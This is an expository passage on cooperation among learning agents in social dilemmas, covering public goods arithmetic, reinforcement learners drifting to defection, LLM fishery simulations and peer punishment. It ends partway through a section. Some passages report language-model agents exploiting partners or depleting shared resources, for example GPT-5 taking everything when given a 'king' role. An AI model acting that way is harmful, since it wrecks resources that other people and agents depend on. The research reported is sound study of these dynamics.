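# Cooperation among learning agents in social dilemmas: sanctions, reputation and contracts

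## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the rules a group can add

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. For example, villagers who share an irrigation canal need to clear its silt every year. Each household would rather leave the work to the others, but if every household does so, the water stops. Shared fisheries and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions have much the same structure. A free-rider is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing its share.

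Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied social dilemmas in people and animals for decades. Computer scientists study them in programs that learn, which have begun to face these dilemmas outside the laboratory. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions automated crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites. Their combined traffic took some of the sites down, so no one could download anything from them.

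### A public goods game in numbers

In a public goods game, players pay into a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, whoever paid. Suppose there are four players with 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player. A token in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, of which each of the four receives 0.4. So the giver is down 0.6 on every token, while the other three are up 1.2 between them. A player's payoff is

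20 − (own gift) + 0.4 × (sum of all four gifts).

Each player ends with 32 if all four give everything and 20 if all four keep everything. A free-rider among three givers ends with 44 (its own 20 plus 24 from the pool), and the givers end with 24 each. The table shows one player's payoff for each possible number of other players who give everything.

| Other players who give 20 | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 |
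|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping than by giving. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is above 1, so that giving increases the total, and below the number of players, so that the giver gets back less than it gave. With a multiplier of 5, the four players would have no dilemma, because each token given would return 1.25 to its giver.

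An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. "Everyone keeps" is an equilibrium of this game, and the only one when the players meet just once. If everyone gives, any one player can gain 12 tokens by keeping instead, so "everyone gives" is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be worse for every player than another outcome, since each player ends with 20 tokens when everyone keeps and 32 when everyone gives.

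Another recurring game in this field involves a common-pool resource. This is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that regrows unless its users take too much. Users cooperate by limiting what they take rather than by contributing. Whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others, and taking too much slows later regrowth. Users therefore face a conflict between present and future gains as well as between their own interests and the group's.

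In a collective-risk dilemma, all players risk losing their savings if their total contributions miss a target. A player can gain by contributing if the contribution brings the group up to the target, but contributions that leave the group short or go beyond the target achieve nothing. No player in the public goods game can gain this way. If the loss is likely enough, there can be an equilibrium in which the group meets the target exactly, alongside the one in which nobody contributes.

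With two players and two choices, the public goods problem becomes the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use the traditional letters for its payoffs: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. They count a game as a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and players have at least one of two reasons to defect. These are greed (T > R), when defecting against a cooperator pays better than cooperating with one, and fear (P > S), when defecting against a defector pays better than cooperating with one.

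The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt, in which it takes two hunters to win the big prize, has only fear. This definition is looser than the one-line version above because it includes Stag Hunt, where a player who is sure of its partner does best to cooperate. The public goods example has both temptations. A player who contributes nothing gets 44 instead of 32 when the others contribute, and 20 instead of 8 when they don't.

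### Two kinds of learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) explains that a neural network usually encodes the policy, which starts out random. The agent starts with no information about apples or neighbours, and its actions are as basic as "move forward" and "turn left". Training gradually adjusts the network so that actions that brought high rewards become more frequent.

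Q-learning is one of the standard methods, and Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, give its rule. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. When the action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent moves its estimate a small way towards

r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′),

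where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts against present reward.

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives the rules and history of a game as text and chooses actions in it. It starts with habits, including cooperative ones, learned from human writing and the developer's later training. It may play without further training, adapting only to the history it receives. Researchers can also train it by reinforcement learning on the game's payoffs, which makes it a reinforcement-learning agent as well.

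### Why learners drift to defection

When four reinforcement-learning agents play the public goods game and each learns from its own payoff, an agent earns 0.6 more by keeping a token than by giving it away, whatever the other three do. The learning rule therefore makes keeping more likely. The agent's reward does not include the 1.2 that the others together lose. As all four learn to keep their tokens, their payoffs fall from 32 towards 20. Nothing in an agent's update connects this fall with its own keeping, because the fall in its payoff comes from what the other three have learned.

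Du and colleagues describe the underlying problem as non-stationarity. Q-learning provably finds the best policy in a fixed environment with finitely many states, but here each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it changes whenever they learn.

Experiments support the argument. Piche and colleagues trace the result for small neural networks to Sandholm and Crites in 1996, whose learners settled on permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues asked whether language models, which tend to cooperate, would do better.

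Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were trained by standard reinforcement learning, each on its own reward, in three two-player games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and the choices relabelled A and B so that the models could not simply repeat textbook answers. In the second, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the better hand makes each coin worth 10 to its holder instead of 1. The players exchange messages before each proposes how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both players do best by telling the truth and leaving the coins to whoever values them more.

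After training, every model earned the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them had earned more than that before training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins. Pairs of these agents earned 27.5 each per round, compared with 49.9 for pairs trained on the sum of both players' rewards. The reward signal is therefore enough to produce the drift toward greedy play, which can't be explained by ignorance of what cooperation is or by a lack of communication.

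However, when Piche and colleagues replaced the standard update with one called Advantage Alignment, most training runs ended in cooperation, but two of eight still ended in greedy play. The method adds a term to each agent's update. The term reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well lately and discourages those actions when it has been doing badly. The resulting agents cooperate with partners who cooperate and stop when they defect. The method needs access to the partner's reward signal during training.

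Plain Q-learning does not always lead to defection either. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners can learn the cooperative strategy Pavlov even if both begin by always defecting. Pavlov repeats its last move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. The proof holds under explicit conditions and assumes self-play, in which the learner faces a copy of itself. Simulations without that assumption still produce cooperation most of the time.

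In both exceptions, the game has only two players, and each player's next move depends on what happened before. A learner whose partner reacts to its last move may discover that defecting lowers its later rewards.

### What repetition can and cannot do

Game theory gives an exact condition for when such reactions are enough. Suppose the four players of the public goods game meet repeatedly, with probability d that each round is followed by another. Suppose also that they all use the harshest form of retaliation, in which each player gives everything until somebody fails to, then keeps everything in every later round.

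A player who considers defecting this round gains 12 at once, 44 instead of 32. In every later round it gets 20 instead of 32, a loss of 12 each time. The number of later rounds it can expect is

d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d).

Defection therefore does not pay as long as 12 ≤ d/(1 − d) × 12, which holds when d is at least one half. In the general notation,

T − R ≤ d/(1 − d) × (R − P).

The threat deters defection only if the one-off gain from defecting is at most d/(1 − d) times what a player loses in each later round without cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this requires d ≥ 1/3. The threat is also credible, because once everyone else keeps, no player gains by giving. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the discount γ plays the same role as d, so an agent that gives later rounds little weight is as hard to deter as one that expects few of them.

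The condition establishes only that cooperation is stable once the players reach it. "Everyone always keeps" remains an equilibrium for every value of d. If learners start near mutual defection, or slide into it during training, the existence of a better equilibrium does not move them out of it. This is how Piche and colleagues could find greedy play in repeated games.

Retaliation works less well in groups because a player who stops giving hurts everyone, not just the free-rider. To punish one free-rider in a group of four, the three givers must also stop giving to each other. Group size has less effect on the threshold for d, which rises only to about 0.62 with 100 players and the same multiplier. A single mistake is enough to set off retaliation. If each of four players keeps by mistake in 2% of rounds, cooperation has roughly a one in five chance of surviving 20 rounds. With 100 players,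 the chance that nobody makes a mistake in the first round is 13%. Retaliation also requires that players can see what the others did and that they keep meeting the same ones.

### Dilemmas that unfold in space and time

In all the games so far, cooperating is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that in life it is a property of a whole course of behaviour, which an agent must learn to carry out while still learning whether to cooperate. They introduced sequential social dilemmas, which are games of many small steps in which one can sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, and in which the long-run payoffs of those policies satisfy the inequalities for R, P, S and T. To measure the payoffs, they trained agents under different conditions, matched the resulting policies against each other and averaged the scores.

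Their two examples show why the extra detail matters. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game after two hits. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close when one of them catches it. Both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma payoff matrix, which leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn. When the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. The extra capacity helped agents with the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

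In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues extended the idea to groups of five and built two environments that much later work uses.

Cleanup is a public goods game. Agents move about a grid and earn 1 for each apple they collect from a field. A river away from the field supplies the apples with water, but waste keeps accumulating in it. Apples appear more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop appearing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins just past that point, so an agent has to leave the field and clean the river before any apples appear. Cleaning earns nothing. An agent that stays in the field while others clean corresponds to the free-rider in the worked example.

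Agents can cooperate here in more than one way. Hertz and colleagues point out that having a few permanent cleaners saves travelling time but leaves those cleaners with less than the rest, whereas agents that take turns at the river can be efficient and equal.

Harvest is a common-pool resource. Apples again earn 1 each, but they regrow only near other apples. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of producing a new apple if three or more apples lie within two squares, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. A patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but the group does best if everyone leaves a few apples on every patch.

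In both environments, agents can fine each other with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Even with this penalty available, agents that learned only from their own reward failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes such tests much faster to run. Its nine environments, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest, run on graphics processors and train agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot, the earlier benchmark. Agents that learned from their own reward had an average return of 0 in the suite's Clean Up and 67 in its open version of Harvest. When every agent received the whole group's reward, the averages were 970 and 420. Apples grow in Clean Up only if at least three agents clean, while in the open Harvest a single defector does severe damage by taking the last apple on a patch, which then cannot regrow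 even if the others hold back.

Giving every agent the group's total reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions earned the reward, and lets it idle while others work. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues got the best return, 1,780, when each agent's reward counted a neighbour's gain at half the value of its own. The larger problem is that pooling needs one designer who sets the rewards of all the agents. Crawlers that belong to rival companies have no such designer. Each company trains for its own ends, so the group can only change the game between the agents.

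### What a group can add

An institution is a standing rule or body that changes which actions are possible or the payoffs they bring. Many institutions work through sanctions, which are penalties imposed on an agent for what it did, such as a fine, a loss of access or exclusion. In the worked example, keeping all 20 tokens gains a player 12, so a fine of more than 12 that is sure to be imposed makes giving the better choice. If the group catches free-riders only half the time, the fine must exceed 24. Unlike the threat to stop giving, a fine affects only the free-rider. But someone has to pay to impose it, and members may leave that to each other, just as they may with giving.

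Reputation is information about an agent's past behavior that reaches agents it has not yet met. It can deter free-riding even when players keep changing partners, because a free-rider's next partner can refuse to deal with it.

A contract is an agreement, binding once accepted, that moves payoffs between the parties according to what they do. Suppose all four players sign a contract under which each pays the others a total of 0.7 for every token it withholds. A token kept is then worth 0.3 to its owner and a token given still returns 0.4, so each player does better by giving, even in a single round, though the four might not all agree to sign.

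Researchers differ on what a society of self-interested learning agents must add to a social dilemma to sustain cooperation. Some think it needs no new rule, only agents with the right dispositions. Others emphasize punishment by peers, or by a shared authority that sanctions on everyone's behalf. Still others rely on reputation and the freedom to choose partners, or on binding agreements. In practice groups often combine these approaches, since a contract needs someone to enforce it and an enforcer needs to know who did what.

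## The view that agents' own dispositions are enough

The learners that drifted into defection were each rewarded only for their own payoff. Most people care about more than that. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but Hughes and colleagues point out that most people offer between 10% and 50%. So one way to sustain cooperation is to change the agents rather than the game.

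There is a good case for relying on agents' own dispositions. An agent that dislikes getting ahead of its neighbours gains less from free-riding. Agents that can talk can agree on a limit. Even a selfish agent has some reason to spare a fishery if it understands that the fish will otherwise be gone next month. None of this requires a fine, a record of past conduct or an enforcer, all of which somebody has to provide. Dispositions also work when nobody is watching, while a fine deters only those who expect to be caught. Language models already have cooperative habits, so their developers would not have to start from nothing.

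### A taste for fairness

The best-known formula for such a disposition comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999. If N players earn r₁, …, r_N, player i's utility is

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other players. The α term is often called envy. It lowers the player's utility whenever others earn more. The β term, guilt, lowers it whenever the player earns more than others.

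In the public goods game with four players, a free-rider among three givers ends with 44 while they end with 24. It is 20 ahead of each of them, so its utility is 44 − 20β. If it had given everything, all four would have ended with 32 and neither term would apply, so its utility would be 32. Giving is therefore better for a player with β above 0.6.

That result depends on the other players. Suppose one of the four feels no guilt and always keeps its tokens. A second player who gives ends with 24, behind the free-rider's 44. If this player keeps as well, it gets 36 and feels guilt only towards the two remaining givers, who have 16 each. Giving is then better only if β exceeds 0.9 + α/2. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, and such a player would need a β above 1.8. But anyone with a β above 1 would throw away their own money just to reduce their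 lead over others. So a single free-rider can be enough to stop three fair-minded players from cooperating.

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues built this formula into reinforcement-learning agents. They had to adapt it because players in a game of many small steps earn their rewards at different moments. Each agent therefore sees every player's running total, in which rewards count for less as they age, and compares its own with the others'. The researchers trained groups of five in Cleanup, where someone has to clean the river before apples grow, and in Harvest, where overpicking destroys the apple patches.

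In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. Envy did not help there, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement, but a single envious agent among the five could keep the apples growing by fining the agents that picked too much.

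The Harvest result is therefore poor evidence that dispositions are enough. Envy worked through punishment, and the fines took away a very large part of what the group had gained. The Cleanup result needed no punishment, but it required a group of mostly guilty agents. Hughes and colleagues describe these agents as "quite exploitable", as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

Their experiments also suggest why fairness helped. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. An agent that strips a patch suffers the consequences much later, so it has difficulty learning by trial and error that its own action caused them. Guilt and envy give it an immediate warning. An agent that could work out the consequences in advance might not need that warning.

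### Talk and foresight in a shared fishery

Language-model agents can at least try to do that. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had them manage a common-pool resource in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately and simultaneously how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if less than 5 tons remain, the fish never recover.

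When the lake is full, the group can catch 50 tons, or 10 each, and the lake will be full again the next month. If they do this for a year, each fisher catches 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 each. Under the rules, the fishers cannot fine or exclude anyone.

The researchers tested fifteen models, with five copies of the same model in each group. They ran each model five times on the fishery and five times on each of two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factories share a river. GPT-4o did best, and its groups lasted the full twelve months in 53% of runs. The figure was 47% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 7% for GPT-4. Groups of the other ten models never lasted the full twelve months.

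The averages hide large differences between the scenarios. GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going in all five runs and the pasture in none. A disposition to conserve should not depend on whether the resource is fish or grass. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because agents must track two quantities, such as sheep and grass, but only one in the fishery.

Other results fit the idea that many of these groups failed through poor foresight rather than greed. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The models that were better at working out the safe limit, taking into account what the others were likely to take, also made their resources last longer.

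When the researchers removed discussion for the four models with the best survival rates, the agents overused the resource by 22% compared with groups that could talk. The researchers also had GPT-4-turbo classify what the agents had said, and a human checker agreed with 72% of its labels. Most of the talk was negotiation or information, and only about 1% was excuses or punishment. The agents mostly used talk to agree on a limit, and hardly ever to threaten each other. This is some of the better evidence for the view that agents can do without enforcement.

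Piatti and colleagues then tried to improve the agents' foresight through universalisation, moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody did that?". They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average. Claude 3 Haiku agents went from no surviving fisheries to five out of five, but they still lost the river every time.

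It is unclear how much of this improvement came from moral reasoning, because the added sentence also included the largest sustainable catch, which many of the models had failed to work out. A prompt with the same question but without the number would have separated the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of being given the answer.

The researchers also tested the effect of adding an agent that does not share the group's attitude. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable practice. A newcomer then joined with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. Survival fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. In some runs the four persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no other way to restrain it when persuasion failed.

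### What newer models do

The models in that study are now old, and several newer ones do better among equals. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game for twelve rounds with four agents and a pool of 120 dollars that doubles each round. Of the six models in his main results, five sustained the pool in every run, including GPT-5 and o3. The sixth, o4-mini, had a survival rate of only 40%.

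However, the immediate temptation to take is weaker in this version than in GovSim. An agent that takes 3 dollars earns 1 point, but it would have earned 0.75 points by leaving them, because the players also share in whatever remains. Taking the money therefore gains the agent only 0.25 points, whereas a fish left in GovSim's lake earns it nothing that month.

Borah was mainly interested in what happens when one agent has more power. In one version, a "king" moves last, sees what the others took and may take everything that is left. The same model plays all four roles. With GPT-4o, the pool still survived in every run. GPT-5, which had never failed among equals, failed every time, and across the six models the survival rate fell by 77% on average. GPT-5's training and habits were the same in both games, so its restraint among equals must have depended on how little it could take. A developer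 who tested it only among equals would have wrongly expected it to preserve the pool when it had more power.

Restraint is also less common when agents cannot talk. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on GovSim's three scenarios without discussion or the universalisation sentence. Agents that simply reasoned about the situation lasted, on average, a little over three of the twelve months (27%).

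The researchers also compared three methods that make each agent predict what the others will do. Two helped, with averages of 32% and 47%. The third lowered the average to 16%, and in the river story its agents used up the resource in the first month of every game. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. So although thinking about the lake favours restraint, predicting what the neighbours will do may lead agents to harvest sooner.

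Their own method raised the average to 85%. It has each agent work out whether one agent's gain is another's loss and, if so, divide the resource into shares and take only its own. This worked without communication because all five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions. Agents from rival companies would not share instructions. In some later simulated fisheries, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents can write rules for themselves, but then the group is relying on an institution and not only on the agents' dispositions.

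### When users copy whoever earns more

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which agents were in the group. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own agents and can switch if someone else's agent earns more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated that process with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

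They used three games, each lasting 20 rounds, in which agents either cooperate or defect:

- In the public goods game, an agent keeps 1 point or pays it into a pool that doubles.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, an agent again keeps or pays 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group pays.
- In the common-pool game, an agent takes either an equal share of the stock or half that amount. If everyone takes a full share in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19.

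The agents could not communicate. After each round they learned how many others had cooperated, but not which ones.

The researchers asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, which played the games in the model's place. Half of the requests asked for a "Collective" attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a "Selfish" one. This gave 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game. Using programs made it practical to run very large groups.

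The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, they played in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (their payoff − own payoff))),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and s sets how much they matter. With s = 1, the value in the main experiment, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time. The probability rises to 73% if the peer earned the maximum and the user earned the minimum. Users also switched at random now and then. The table shows the averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% for the lowest total payoff the group could earn and 100% for the highest.

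| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The 23% in the collective-risk dilemma is also a collapse, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores about 24%. The lowest possible score in that game goes to a group that falls one contributor short of the threshold.

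The return on contributing also changed with group size. In the public goods game, an agent gets back 0.5 of each point it contributes in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss per point almost doubles. This is realistic for many large dilemmas, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of the larger loss.

The results for groups of 4 are weaker evidence for dispositions than they first appear. If payoffs had no influence on copying, about half of the users would be Collective on average. The 40% and 56% in the table are not far from that, so Collective users may have survived partly because selection was weak. When Willis and colleagues raised s to 4, the share of Collective users in groups of 4 fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the common-pool game.

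Welfare in the common-pool game nevertheless rose to 94%. Cooperative dispositions contributed little to this, since by then 87% of users had the Selfish version of Gemini, whose strategies happen to manage a small shared stock well.

The study has other limits. The three models are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, and the researchers set them to low reasoning effort. Real users also stay with an assistant for reasons unrelated to its earnings. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk rather than a forecast.

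### Can group selection or training keep dispositions stable?

Defenders of the view have two replies. The first is that selection can also act on groups, which Willis and colleagues use to explain why Collective users did fairly well in small groups. A random group of 4 will sometimes consist entirely of Collective users, and if such groups earn much more than others, people will copy their members.

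Yet random grouping gives Collective and Selfish users much the same partners on average. A Selfish user grouped with three Collective users should do better than they do, unless they react to its defection. Many of the strategies did react. Gemini's typical Collective strategy in the public goods game was close to one that cooperates only if all three others cooperated in the previous round. A defector facing such strategies in a group of 4 soon loses the benefits of cooperation, but in a group of 64, one more defector makes little difference to what the others see. The cooperation that survived in small groups may therefore owe more to retaliation than to goodwill, and retaliation is known to work badly in large groups.

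The other reply is that developers can train dispositions into agents, so that users cannot simply switch them off. The Advantage Alignment runs by Piche and colleagues are some evidence that training can work, though only in two-player games. Willis and colleagues leave prosocial training and cooperative default instructions for future tests, so their simulation does not show whether either would work.

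It does show an obstacle to such training. Users in the simulation could switch models as well as attitudes. In groups of 64, the Selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk dilemma. Groups made up only of this version had come close to the worst possible result in the public goods game. If real users behaved similarly, developers would face a social dilemma of their own, because a developer who trained restraint into its model would lose users to one who did not.

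## The view that peers must punish free-riders

The four fishers in GovSim could only try to talk a greedy newcomer out of overfishing. People will often pay to punish a free-rider, as the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in experiments published in 2000 and 2002. They took the public goods game from the worked example and added a second stage, in which players saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. In the 2002 experiments, each token spent this way took three from its target. No two players met more than once, so a punisher could not profit from the target behaving better later.

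Without the punishment stage, contributions in such games usually start at about half of the tokens and fall from round to round. In the final round, people gave an average of 3.0 tokens when they could not punish and 15.2 when they could. These figures come from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), which bases them on the 2002 experiments and a later ten-round study.

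Like any fine, peer punishment does not harm the other contributors, and it needs no central body. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* that having no central body could suit peer-to-peer networks, whose members may not agree on a punisher to trust.

### What it costs to deter a free-rider

A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so. Each token spent on punishment removes three from the free-rider, so the punishers must together spend more than 4 to make keeping the worse choice. If they can spend only whole tokens, they must spend 5, which removes 15.

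| Situation | Free-rider's payoff | Average payoff of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give | – | 32 | 128 |
| One keeps, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| One keeps, the others spend 5 on punishment | 29 | 22.3 | 96 |
| All four keep | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Punishment makes everyone, including the punishers, worse off in the round in which it happens. It benefits the group only if it changes what players do later, or if the threat alone deters free-riding. If nobody free-rides, nobody has to spend anything on punishment, and the group earns the full 128.

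Whether players can afford to punish depends on how many others free-ride. With 100 players and the same multiplier, a player gains 19.68 tokens by keeping 20, so the other 99 need to spend a little under 0.07 tokens each to deter one free-rider. A lone giver among three free-riders would have to spend more than 12 tokens to deter them all, but has earned only 8. Peer punishment can therefore protect existing cooperation more easily than it can start cooperation.

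### Who pays for the punishment?

Suppose the same four players will meet again, and one of the three givers pays the whole 5-token cost of punishing the free-rider. If the free-rider then gives in the next round, the punisher earns 32 instead of 24, which more than recovers the cost. However, the other two givers also earn 8 more, and they have paid nothing. They are second-order free-riders, who cooperate but leave the cost of punishing to others. Each of the three would rather wait for somebody else to punish, and if they all wait, the free-rider goes unpunished.

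Self-interested players have even less reason to punish when they know which round is the last. Punishing in that round brings no later benefit, so they don't do it. A free-rider who foresees this will keep its tokens in the last round whatever happened earlier, so punishing in the second-to-last round changes nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The people in the 2002 experiments punished anyway, although they never met the same player again. A theory of selfish players cannot explain this, and designers cannot assume that artificial agents will punish too.

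One proposed solution is a metanorm, a rule that members must also punish anyone who fails to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi note the danger of an infinite regress, since somebody must then punish those who ignore the metanorm. But the amounts shrink at each step. If a member saves 3 tokens by not punishing, a fine of slightly more than 3 tokens deters that member, and the others spend slightly more than 1 token to impose it. Anyone who refuses to help with that fine saves at most about 1 token, which the others can take away for about a third of a token. After a few steps, even a slight wish to fit in could outweigh the saving.

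Research on cultural evolution offers a similar explanation. According to *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the habit of punishing can spread within a group because members conform to what others do, and then between groups because people copy those who do well.

The difference in earnings between punishers and second-order free-riders also shrinks when punishment succeeds. If one free-rider appears every hundred rounds and three punishers share the 5 tokens, each spends less than 0.02 tokens per round. But the group may not notice when punishers become rare, because everyone behaves the same way until a free-rider appears. By then, there may be too few punishers left to deter it.

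Groups can also reward punishers, for example by letting them take something from the offender. Punishers can also benefit through reputation if other agents prefer partners who have punished free-riders. Members can also contribute to a fund before play starts, which reveals who has refused to contribute even when nobody is free-riding. Such a fund is a step towards pool punishment, in which a shared body imposes the sanctions.

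### Punishment of cooperators

In a study published in 2008, the economists Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the public goods game with punishment in 16 cities around the world. Some players punished people who had contributed more than they did, as well as free-riders. The researchers called punishment of these higher contributors antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities and common in others. Where it was common, the option to punish raised cooperation much less.

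In the worked example, suppose a giver expects to lose 6 tokens to antisocial punishers. Keeping then leaves a player 18 tokens better off than giving, instead of 12, so the others must fine a free-rider more than 18 tokens to deter them. That costs the punishers more than 6 tokens instead of more than 4. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the punishment a player expects for keeping and for giving, so a group can punish a great deal without encouraging anyone to cooperate.

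Revenge is one motive for antisocial punishment. A free-rider who has lost tokens may punish the generous players, guessing that they were responsible. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention another motive, which is that agents competing for partners can make themselves look better by damaging a rival. They also criticise many earlier studies for letting agents punish only defectors. Such studies rule out antisocial punishment, so they probably make peer punishment look better than it is.

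### Teaching agents whom to punish

Reinforcement-learning agents have no initial tendency to punish. The ordinary learners trained by Hughes and colleagues could fine each other, yet they failed to reach good outcomes. An agent that fines a free-rider loses reward immediately. Any benefit comes much later, after the target has learned to behave differently, and the whole group shares it. An agent may therefore learn to stop fining before the fines have changed the target's behavior.

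In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a motive to punish and a way to learn what their group disapproves of. They called the design the Classifier Norm Model.

Vinitsky and colleagues' method depends on all sanctions being public. Agents can "zap" each other with a beam, and an agent has an opportunity to sanction another whenever the other is in range. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping as approval. All agents receive a record of every opportunity, showing who was in range of whom, what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. They don't see each other's rewards, which the agents with guilt and envy had to know. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to a database of drivers honking at each other, which both human drivers and self-driving cars could use.

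Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes the image a potential punisher saw and estimates the probability Ψ of a zap. Training reduces an error that equals −log Ψ if there was a zap and −log(1 − Ψ) if there was not. For example, the error after a zap is about 0.1 if Ψ was 0.9, but 2.3 if Ψ was 0.1. The classifier receives no labels for good or bad behaviour, so it learns only what the group tends to punish.

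Its estimate then changes the reward for punishing. On top of what it earns in the game, an agent receives

- +α if it zaps another agent when Ψ is at least 0.5,
- −β if it zaps another agent when Ψ is below 0.5,
- 0 if it doesn't zap.

The agent's policy also takes the classifier's output as an input. The agent therefore has a reason to punish behaviour that the group punishes, and its ordinary reward gives it a reason to avoid that behaviour itself.

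Early in training, the agents fire roughly at random. If they hit idle agents slightly more often than busy ones, the classifiers can learn this pattern. The extra reward then leads agents to zap idlers more, which gives the classifiers clearer examples. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

### What the Classifier Norm Model achieved

The researchers tested the model in two games that require agents to agree on a common goal as well as to share the work.

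In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents eat berries of three colours and can replant berries in a different colour. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best if it concentrates on one. Half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half get it from green ones, while nobody prefers blue. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent would rather leave the planting to others.

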